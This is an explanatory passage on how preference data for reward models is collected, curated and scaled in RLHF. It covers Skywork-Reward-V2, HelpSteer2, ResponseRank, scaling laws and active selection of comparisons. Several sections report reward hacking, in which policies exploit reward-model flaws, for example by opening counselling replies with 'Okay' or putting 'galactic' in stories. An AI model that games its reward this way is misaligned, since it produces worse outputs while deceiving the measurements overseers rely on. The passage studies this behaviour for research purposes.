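WorldPM used its forum votes with almost no processing. The Chinese company Skywork AI started from a larger pool of 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million, which it used to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

*Skywork-Reward-V2* collected preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets. In over 99% of the pairs, language models had written the prompt, the responses or both. After removing duplicates, the team curated the pairs in two stages.

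The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs, starting with 80,000 from the company's previous dataset. It ran for eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. Annotators check a sample of pairs. They work from a language model's notes on the type of task, how contested the answer is and what a good response needs. They can use search engines and language models, but they make the final decision.
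2. The team trains a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tests it on the human-checked pairs.
3. Where the reward model is wrong or unsure, the team looks for similar pairs in the unchecked pool. If the reward model gives the human label a probability p of 0.5 or less, the team fetches up to eight pairs. Otherwise it fetches 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95.
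4. Several language models label the new pairs and vote. Their instructions include similar human-checked pairs as examples.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically, using the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs. A pair passed if its original label matched the output of the second model and of either the first model or the language models. In a later check, people agreed with 86% of the filter's decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

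### What people, language models and volume each added

The most informative ablation compares different ways of treating the pairs that had accumulated by each round. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Treatment of the pairs | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
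| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, with rejected pairs put back and their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model beyond its starting point. Human guidance made the largest difference, and the gain from reversing labels suggests that many of the discarded pairs were mislabelled rather than useless.

Human annotation helped most when annotators could check facts and run code. In a separate test on a single round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. With the language model's notes, they raised it by 1.1 points, and when they could also use search engines and language models, by 3.2. The 0.4-point gain could be chance, because reward models trained on the three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the test began. Language models labelling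 without human examples added only 0.1 points.

Once the pairs were clean, adding more of them helped again. An 8-billion-parameter reward model needed only 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair mixture, to pass the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged about 73 on six benchmarks. The final model, trained on 26 million pairs, averages 86. The gain is at most 13 points over six and a half doublings of the data, or about two points per doubling.

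Selecting the 290,000 pairs required the labels and reward models from the whole pipeline, so the size of the set understates the work behind it. The team also suggests that $50,000 could pay for more than a million curated pairs. But at its assumed prices, 50,000 human-checked pairs (50 cents each) and 500,000 pairs labelled by language models (5 cents each) would use up that budget before the second stage began.

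### Better labels or a closer match to the tests?

As a control, the team trained reward models on each of 39 existing public datasets and on all of them pooled. The model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4 across seven benchmarks, and the one trained on the pooled data averaged 68.9. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the curated mixture averaged 85.8.

The same control shows how much a score depends on the benchmark. Training on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena gave the highest score of any dataset on a benchmark made from such votes (69.4%), but only 58.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways a reward model's scores. The curated mixture may also have benefited from resembling the benchmarks, since its annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and the benchmarks consist largely of pairs with a clear winner. The team suspects that this explains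 part of the improvement.

Copied test questions are a less likely explanation. The company's previous dataset, described in *Skywork-Reward* (2024), did contain pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts, 4,957 of them according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). When the company removed them and retrained its 8-billion-parameter model, the RewardBench score rose by 0.6 points, so the overlap had not inflated the earlier score. The new project started from the cleaned version and dropped every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. A stricter search, which also covered the responses and looked for runs as short as five words, found no further real overlap. These checks cannot detect training pairs that merely resemble the test pairs in style and subject.

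Later tests are more useful for telling the two explanations apart. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses to each prompt in different styles, then reworded the prompt so that only one style suited it. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the pairs on which two reward models disagreed most and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which model was right. The table compares Skywork's old and new reward models, both built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama.

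| Test | Old model (80,000 pairs) | New model (26 million pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven benchmarks | 70.1% | 85.8% |
| RMGAP | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| Pairs with the largest disagreements | 44.1% | 24.9% |

The 16-point lead shrinks to three points on RMGAP, and the new model ranked last of ten on the final test. When two reward models pick different winners, one of them must be wrong, so the average score across models on that test is about 50% however good they are. The test also used extreme cases, about 90 pairs per model, and a single language model judged them. These limits weaken the evidence against the new model, but a generally better model should still not rank last.

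Training policies with the reward models gives some evidence that the improvement is real. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's average score on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, while the old one lowered it to 31.6. The prompts came from Skywork's own data pool, which probably favoured the new model. Curation clearly improved the labels, since the ablations started from the same pairs, but the 16-point gain probably overstates the reward model's improvement on unfamiliar data.

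### HelpSteer2: several ratings for every response

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a small dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Most prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The team grouped them into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across topics, with extra weight on the most complex prompts. The two responses always came from different sources, mostly language models of various sizes.

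About 1,000 annotators rated HelpSteer2's responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more did so if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. HelpSteer2 kept the three ratings that agreed best, removed unreliable annotators and dropped prompts where large disagreements remained. In all, it discarded about half of the annotations.

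Raters' agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.71 with clearer guidelines and quality checks, and to 0.79 after the final filtering. Part of this rise is automatic, because discarding ratings that disagree makes the remaining ones agree more. The filter removes some careless ratings, but also some that reflect real differences of taste.

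A reward model built on NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 scored 92.0% on the original RewardBench, the highest score on its main leaderboard on 12 June 2024. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model has since reached 96.4%. To separate the data from the base model, the team also trained Llama 3 70B on four datasets:

| Training data for Llama 3 70B | RewardBench | Its section of older preference data |
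|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant (volunteers' ratings) | 79.1% | 66.7% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer (the first version, one annotator per response) | 66.1% | 67.7% |

Changing the data shifted the score by 10 to 23 points, while switching from the 70-billion to the 340-billion-parameter base added only 3.2. HelpSteer2's advantage also depends on the test. It disappears in the last column, where Anthropic's data did best, probably because that section contains data of the same kind.

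The loss also contributed. NVIDIA's reward model learned to predict all five ratings instead of which response won. A rating shows how good a response is, and a separate rating for verbosity helps the model tell length from quality. In Skywork's control, which used ordinary comparisons, HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6 on the seven benchmarks, below the pooled data. That control was probably unfair to small datasets, because Skywork's development runs lasted one epoch with 256 pairs per step, which would be about 40 steps for HelpSteer2. NVIDIA had trained for two epochs with half as many pairs per step, so its model had about four times as many updates.

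### Ranking comparisons by strength

HelpSteer2's ratings require extra work from annotators. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) tries to recover some of the same information from signals a dataset may already contain, such as how much annotators agreed or how quickly they decided.

Suppose someone strongly prefers response A to C but only slightly prefers A to B. If r is the score, then r(A) − r(C) is larger than r(A) − r(B), so r(B) > r(C), even though nobody compared B with C. We couldn't infer this from two yes-or-no labels alone. Most datasets use each response only once, so in practice the information about preference strength reaches other responses through the features they share.

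The method sorts a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. For two comparisons, with score margin m₁ for the stronger preference and m₂ for the weaker one, the model gives the order a probability of

e^(m₁) / (e^(m₁) + e^(m₂) + 1) × e^(m₂) / (e^(m₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator represents a dummy comparison with a margin of zero, which always comes last and so pushes the real margins above zero. The second factor equals σ(m₂), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. A group with only one comparison has the ordinary loss.

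If the margins are 2 for the strong preference and 0.5 for the weak one, the loss (minus the logarithm of this probability) is 0.78. If the margins are swapped, it is 1.93. The ordinary loss totals 0.60 in both cases. Four yes-or-no labels carry at most 4 bits, and the order of four comparisons can add at most 4.6 more, because there are 24 possible orders.

Only the order within a group matters, so the signal doesn't have to be comparable across groups. For example, response times can be compared within each annotator's work, so that a slow reader's choices don't all look like weak preferences.

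Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref. Ranking by annotator agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points, averaged over 30 runs, and did as well as the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer pairs. Response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair. Ranking by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be chance.

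The method reduces the number of pairs needed, but not the number of labels. Measuring agreement took four judgements per pair, so a developer who would otherwise buy one label per pair would pay 2.8 times as much (0.7 × 4). The method is most useful when the extra judgements already exist. Soft labels, such as 0.75 when three of four annotators agree, would use the same information, but the main experiment doesn't include them.

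The ordinary reward models in this experiment did best on unseen MultiPref pairs after two epochs, but a third epoch raised their RewardBench 2 score, with most of the gain in the category for staying on topic. This makes it more plausible that the second-epoch gains in the RewardBench 2 experiments hid some overfitting.

### Small sets and learned weights in 2026

Developers still train reward models on fairly small datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 82,000 pairs, including HelpSteer2 and its successor. It added pairs in which a stronger language model wrote the bad response and a weaker one wrote the good response, to keep the reward model from judging responses by which model wrote them. *CE-RM* (2026) cut Skywork's 80,000 pairs to the 29,000 that a small language model judged wrongly or inconsistently. This concentrates training on hard pairs, but probably also on mislabelled ones.

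In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use a small trusted set to weight each comparison instead of either keeping or deleting it. They train a reward model, calculate how slightly raising each comparison's weight would have changed the model's loss on the trusted set, adjust the weights and repeat.

They applied this to 155,577 Chatbot Arena votes, using about 6,800 trusted pairs on science, maths and coding. A half-billion-parameter reward model reached a loss of 0.578 on unseen pairs of that kind, 15% lower than with equal weights. The best method that deleted pairs instead of weighting them reached 0.619. Adding 110,000 pairs labelled cheaply by Google's Gemini to 45,000 human votes gave no improvement over the votes alone when all pairs counted equally, but with learned weights the mixture did better than either source.

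The trusted pairs were also more useful for setting the weights than as training data. Using 250 of them to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower loss than training on all of them. Weights learned with the small model also improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a developer can learn the weights once with a small model and reuse them for larger ones. The stated goal here is a close match to the test. A comparison gets a high weight only if it helps with the trusted set, so a different trusted set would give high weights to different comparisons.

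## Policy quality against the number of comparisons: experiments with a simulated judge

Most of the results so far concern the reward model's accuracy. To measure how policy quality depends on the number of comparisons, researchers must train reward models on datasets of many sizes, optimise a policy against each one to varying degrees and judge the responses every time. This requires many judgements, so the main experiments here use a gold reward model as the judge.

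### OpenAI's sweep of dataset sizes

In the 2022 experiments that showed the gold score rising and then falling, Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With more comparisons, policies reached higher gold scores and overoptimised less, in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 took as many training steps as one pass over 8,000, but only lowered the loss to 0.684 and did not change the gold score.

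The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is probably not a general minimum, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be an artefact of their set-up. It was no lower for larger reward models, which was unexpected and contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

They also found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Their best-of-N curve, d(α − βd), has a maximum of α²/(4β), so a formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons would predict the best result a dataset can give. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but their dependence on dataset size was "not as cleanly described".

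One example in the paper shows that the simulated judge, the gold model, can score a wrong answer above the right one. A policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a small proxy model ranked its answers. The top-ranked of 10 answers was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The top-ranked of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The top-ranked of 30,000 described a pothole that lets water in and scored 0.55.

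### A limit of √min(log M, K)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing law. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of K and log M limits policy quality. Optimising further helps when K is smaller, but only more comparisons help when log M is smaller.

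The argument treats optimisation as picking the best item from a list. If response quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n random responses is expected to beat the average by at most σ√(2 log n). This bound becomes more accurate as n grows.

| Responses to choose from | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the best one, in standard deviations | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
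| √(2 log n) | 2.15 | 3.03 | 3.72 | 4.29 |

The proof of the bound is short. Let x be a response's lead over the average. For any positive t, e^(tx) for the best response is at most the sum of e^(tx) over all n responses, and for a bell curve this sum averages n × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the best response's average lead is at most

(log n)/t + tσ²/2.

This is smallest at t = √(2 log n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log n).

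M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Responses in this model are independent, so the labels carry no information about responses outside the dataset, and choosing one of those gives average quality. The data therefore limit the policy to the quality of the best of 2M responses, even if it uses the labels perfectly. If only a share p of responses suits a given prompt, this limit becomes σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

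The limit from the KL budget is similar. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of about log N − 1, so a budget of K allows an N roughly proportional to e^K. Replacing n with e^K gives σ√(2K). The paper proves this bound for any policy within the budget, not only best-of-N.

Comparing every pair in a small set of responses comes close to these limits. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 775 responses completely. The same number of comparisons could involve 600,000 responses, but the limits depend on the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, which is only about 1.4 times larger for 600,000 than for 775. With noisy labels, ranking responses by their share of wins also works once there are enough comparisons. This proves that some dataset and some reward model can get near the limit, but not that ordinary training will.

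The law also implies that developers should increase K in step with log M as they collect more comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.69 more KL, which in best-of-N means doubling N. Optimising beyond that risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Because the formula is an upper limit, it levels off when K passes log M and doesn't describe the decline in quality that OpenAI observed.

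### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They paired the responses and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family to label all 300,000 pairs. The proxies were Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained for one pass on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

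The team sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts and applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any N, which assumes that a developer knows the best N. In practice, finding it would require further human judgements.

They fitted a + b × f(M) to the peak scores for four choices of f, with a and b free in each fit. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each fit explains. The last row is for tilting instead of best-of-N. Tilting reweights the sampled responses by e^(score/β), following the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

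| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | clean | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | clean | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. As the number of comparisons M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √log M rises only from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling M adds 0.13 to √log M at the low end of this range and 0.10, or less than 3%, at the high end.

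The evidence for √log M over plain log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well with clean labels and log M fits slightly better with noisy ones, but none of these differences is statistically significant. With clean labels, √log M fits significantly better for the two larger proxies. However, the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When matched at both ends, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

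The predictions of √log M and log M would differ noticeably only on far larger datasets. With 300 million comparisons, a thousand times more data, quality would rise further by 85% of the measured increase under √log M and by 111% under log M. The difference hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to double a dataset.

Gao and colleagues saw almost no learning below 2,000 comparisons, but no such threshold appeared in this experiment. The ten models behind each fit were evenly spaced in √log M, so about three had trained on roughly 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If policy quality had been flat over that range, the fit could not have been as high as 0.992. Better pretraining may explain the difference, since the 2022 proxies started from GPT-3 models, some with only a few million parameters.

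### One label in three altered

For the noisy experiments, the team sampled each label from the Bradley–Terry probability given by the gold scores, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The curve had the same shape but fit the data less closely, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963.

Noise may matter so little to the shape because of the logarithm. If the 33.6% had been random flips, each label would carry about 11% as much information as a clean one by the earlier formula, as if the dataset were about nine times smaller. Dividing M by nine subtracts 2.2 from log M, which lowers √log M by 9% at 300,000 comparisons (from 3.55 to 3.22) and by 19% at 600. The actual noise was probably less harmful, because Bradley–Terry sampling mostly changes the labels of close pairs.

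A good fit with noisy labels is therefore a weak test, because any noise that removes a fixed share of the information produces a similar curve. The noise was also independent across pairs, so the test doesn't cover biases that annotators share, which could stop quality from rising altogether.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that when errors were independent, combining several reward models added to the benefit of more comparisons. In these experiments, 25% of labels were flipped at every dataset size.

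### A good fit but an uncertain explanation

The experiment supports the formula better than the theory behind it. In the theory, a policy gains only by choosing responses that appear in the comparisons. But the test prompts, and almost certainly the responses to them, did not appear in the training data, so the theory, taken literally, would predict no gain. The gains must come from features that the proxies learned on one set of responses and applied to another, which the theory represents only by the share p. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts, but they don't estimate it.

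The size of the KL budget raises a similar problem. With N = 8,192, K is about 8, and log M passes 8 at about 3,000 comparisons. If p were close to 1, K would have been the limit for most of the datasets, and further comparisons should have added nothing. A small p would solve this problem, because the theory's limit depends on log(pM). The fits can't confirm that p is small, however, because a and b were free parameters.

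The gold scores didn't follow a bell curve either. On all four prompts the team examined, they had a longer tail on the low side, so exceptionally good responses were rarer than the theory assumes. The formula still fits, which suggests that it doesn't depend closely on the exact distribution, or that many slowly rising curves would fit equally well.

A more practical difficulty is that the numbers of prompts and training steps grew in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the number of steps rose from 1 to 500. Multiplying M by a constant only shifts its logarithm, so a curve that fits log M fits the logarithm of the number of prompts or steps equally well.

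OpenAI's test with four passes suggests that extra training steps alone do little, at least on small datasets. The number of distinct prompts is a more serious alternative explanation. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on right and wrong solutions to 11,000 maths questions. In one series of runs, they kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In another, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. For the same total amount of data, more questions with fewer solutions each gave better best-of-N results.

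These were correctness labels rather than preferences, but the same probably holds for comparisons. Three hundred pairs from one prompt repeat much of the same information. Spreading 300,000 comparisons over 300,000 prompts would probably produce a better reward model than the largest dataset here did, and the curve might have a different shape.

### From choosing responses to training a policy

Aouad and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning in their experiments. Best-of-N and tilting only choose among responses that the original policy already writes, whereas a policy trained with reinforcement learning can drift towards text that the original would almost never write. The rule for K also doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a budget of 8 isn't equivalent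 in the two methods.

Hou and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-N sampling on maths, coding and science questions. PPO improved a 9-billion-parameter policy much less than the reward model's best-of-N results would suggest. Best-of-N has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses from N responses to each question, while the trained policy writes only one. But when PPO was trained on more than 200,000 prompts, scores on most reasoning tests also rose quickly at first and then hardly changed, even though the reward kept rising.

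Stronger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. This agrees with the 2022 experiments, in which a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The benefit of a given number of comparisons therefore depends on how good the policy already is, and a formula in M and K does not include that factor.

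*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experience at ByteDance, where researchers added five million prompts to the one million they already used for policy training. Results did not improve, and test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined. The reward model rated the policy's answers above a reference answer on about 90% of the new prompts, but when the researchers read the highly rated answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and exploited flaws in the reward model. Prompts for policy training come without preference labels, so adding them trains the policy further to earn a high score but doesn't make the score more accurate.

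The rise and fall also occurs with current models and human preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy on counselling and short stories. The reward model for counselling had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the one for short stories from people's preferences between stories. Quality was measured on external benchmarks.

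| Task | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 |

The reward rose throughout both runs. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". These results show that, within 200 steps, a policy can exploit even a reward model trained on human judgements. They don't test the √log M law, because Baldo and colleagues did not vary the number of comparisons.

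### Fresh comparisons from the improved policy

If a policy drifts away from the responses in the comparisons, developers can collect new comparisons of its current responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), to estimate the benefit of this approach, called iterated RLHF. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total is

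k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the gain over a single round. It is 0.69βd for two rounds, 1.10βd for three and 1.39βd for four, so each round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round, the latest policy, with 410 million parameters, wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The gold model labelled them, and the team trained a new proxy of 70 million parameters for five epochs. They then ran PPO with a very small KL penalty. They compared three ways of using the data:

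- training only on the newest 1,000 comparisons
- sampling from all rounds while keeping the total constant
- pooling all the comparisons collected so far

Pooling gave the best policies. By the fourth round it used four times as many comparisons as the other two methods, so its advantage may come from the extra data.

The result for the newest comparisons alone is more informative because every round uses the same number of comparisons. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive, although the proxy had again trained on only 1,000 comparisons. The difference must come from which responses the comparisons covered. Anthropic's experiment with equal-sized datasets and human judges, described earlier, also suggests this.

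Improvements became small after the third round, as one would expect from the formula, and some overoptimisation remained in every version. The experiment isn't a strict test of the formula, because the most successful versions restarted the policy from its original weights in each round, so the distances did not accumulate. When the team instead continued from the previous round's policy, a heavily overoptimised policy usually failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Its responses had become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to reinforce.

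Retraining does not always solve the problem for larger models either. Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on the faults they had found, and the policy still learned to exploit it. They got better results by having a language model check for suspicious habits during training and subtracting a penalty from the reward when it found any. With these penalties, the best counselling score rose from 3.69 to 3.92 and the best creative writing score from 58.9 to 62.1.

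The √log M law doesn't cover iterated RLHF. Its proof assumes that developers choose the pairs before seeing any labels, and its experiment generated all the responses from one fixed policy. The slow growth therefore applies to adding more comparisons of the same kind. Better-chosen comparisons could help much more. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that ordinary RLHF needed more than 200,000 comparisons to match a policy that had learned online from 20,000.

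## Choosing which comparisons to collect: Google DeepMind's online exploration

Active selection means labelling the comparisons that should improve the reward model most, instead of random ones. Researchers have tried it since the early days of RLHF, at first with mixed results. In 2026 Google DeepMind combined it with continuous training of the policy and reported a tenfold reduction in the number of labels needed.

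### From video clips to chatbot answers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the policy's behaviour. To choose the pairs, the team trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons collected so far. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most.

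On some tasks this rule worked less well than choosing clips at random. The team called it a "crude approximation" and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer was worth. The timing of the comparisons had a clearer effect. When the team collected them all at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on forever.

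In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tried active selection on a language model. They kept the policy, Google's small Gemini Nano, fixed and answered each prompt by best-of-100, so only the reward model could improve. The reward model consisted of ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's internal representation of a response as input. A larger reward model based on Gemini Pro stood in for the annotators. Its labels were noisy enough that two sampled for the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average, so at least a quarter of labels must have gone to the lower-scoring response.

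For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses and a selection rule picked two of them for labelling. The team compared four rules:

- Passive choice takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted scores and ignores uncertainty.
- Variance selection takes the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ten networks.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one network at random and takes its highest-scoring response, then draws again until it gets a different response.

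Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the quality that passive choice reached with 30,000. Variance selection did very well early on but later fell far behind. An example with two networks and four responses shows a likely reason:

| Response | Score from network 1 | Score from network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −3 |
| D | −3 | −1 |

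The two networks estimate A's chance of beating B at 62% and 38%, and C's chance of beating D at 88% and 12%. Variance selection therefore chooses C and D for comparison, although both networks rank them as the two worst responses and best-of-N will never pick either. Double Thompson sampling chooses A and B.

Uncertainty estimates also helped the reward model correct its mistakes. Dwaracherla and colleagues tracked one pair of responses in which the simulated judge preferred the first 57.5% of the time. Under double Thompson sampling, the reward model at times favoured the wrong response, but its range of uncertainty still included the right answer, and it was correct after 40,000 labels. The reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration stayed wrong.

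### How the 2026 method picks a pair

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* returns to variance selection, but with a policy that keeps learning. The policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that Google had already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, 100 small networks predict the outcome of all 120 possible pairings of the 16 responses.
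3. The pair with the largest variance in its predictions goes to the simulated judge, which returns one label.
4. The reward model trains on the 64 new labels.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, using these 64 prompts and another 64 that receive no labels. Then the next batch begins.

The small networks share one large network, which starts as a copy of the policy and turns each response into a list of numbers. The researchers call this arrangement an epistemic neural network, a network that represents its uncertainty by giving many plausible scores instead of one. A separate main scoring layer provides the scores that train the policy. The 100 small networks serve only to choose pairs, and training them does not change the shared network.

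Each of the 100 networks combines a trained part with a fixed random part. The random parts make the networks' predictions differ at the start. As labels arrive, the trained parts all learn to fit them, so the predictions converge for responses similar to those in the data. The labels don't constrain predictions for unfamiliar responses, so the initial differences remain there.

Variance can therefore separate a pair that is close from a pair that the reward model knows little about. Here are the predictions of four networks for three pairs:

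| Pair | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and close | 48%, 52%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Unfamiliar | 10%, 90%, 30%, 70% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Familiar and clear | 97%, 98%, 96%, 97% | 97% | 0.00005 |

A rule that selected pairs with average predictions near 50% would treat the first two pairs as equally useful, even though a label on the unfamiliar pair would change the average prediction far more. Suppose each network is equally likely to be right and the label favours the first response. For the unfamiliar pair, the networks that predicted 90% and 70% become more credible, and the average prediction rises from 50% to 70%. For the close pair, the average rises only to 50.04%, because the networks already agreed that the label would be nearly a coin toss.

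Ordinary held-out loss doesn't measure this difference because it scores one prediction at a time, and the average prediction for both pairs is 50%. The difference appears when a model has to predict two labels for the same pair. If one network predicts 90% and another 10%, the two labels will match 82% of the time whichever network is right, whereas labels on a close pair match half the time. In the 2024 experiments, the reward model with ten networks predicted single choices about as well as an ordinary one but was much better at predicting choices jointly.

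Another way to measure the lack of data is to count similar past comparisons. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) represent a pair by the difference between its two responses' internal representations and check how often past comparisons pointed in the same direction. In the simplest case, where n earlier comparisons had exactly this difference and the rest were unrelated, the uncertainty is proportional to 1/√(1 + n). After 99 comparisons it is a tenth of its initial size, even if the labels split almost evenly. Their method uses this uncertainty as a bonus when training the policy, so the policy keeps writing responses that past comparisons cover poorly.

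*Efficient Exploration at Scale* includes an example of the kind of pair that variance selection chooses. The prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables and fruit is negative or positive. Among the 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and labeling it shows whether the judge accepts an answer outside the two options. Random selection could easily have picked the lowest-variance pair for labeling instead.

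This example uses the networks' initial weights, before any labels. At that stage, the variance can reflect only how differently the shared network represents the two responses. Once labels come in, the variance starts to reflect what the reward model has learned.

Variance selection can still use labels on poor responses, as in the example with C and D. This probably matters less in 2026 because the candidates come from the current policy, which writes fewer poor responses as it improves. In 2024 they always came from the same fixed model. The 2026 policy also learns from low-scoring responses, not only high-scoring ones, so it benefits from knowing which responses are bad. The 2026 paper doesn't compare variance selection with double Thompson sampling, so these explanations are untested.

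Variance selection measures uncertainty about the two responses the judge will compare, but Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some other methods do not. In their example, response 0 is better than responses 1 and 2, which are equally good. The method gives a bonus to responses whose quality relative to response 0 is uncertain, so the policy writes responses 1 and 2. The judge then compares them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with response 0, so the bonus remains. Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, the policy stays clearly worse than the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. To fix this, they compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

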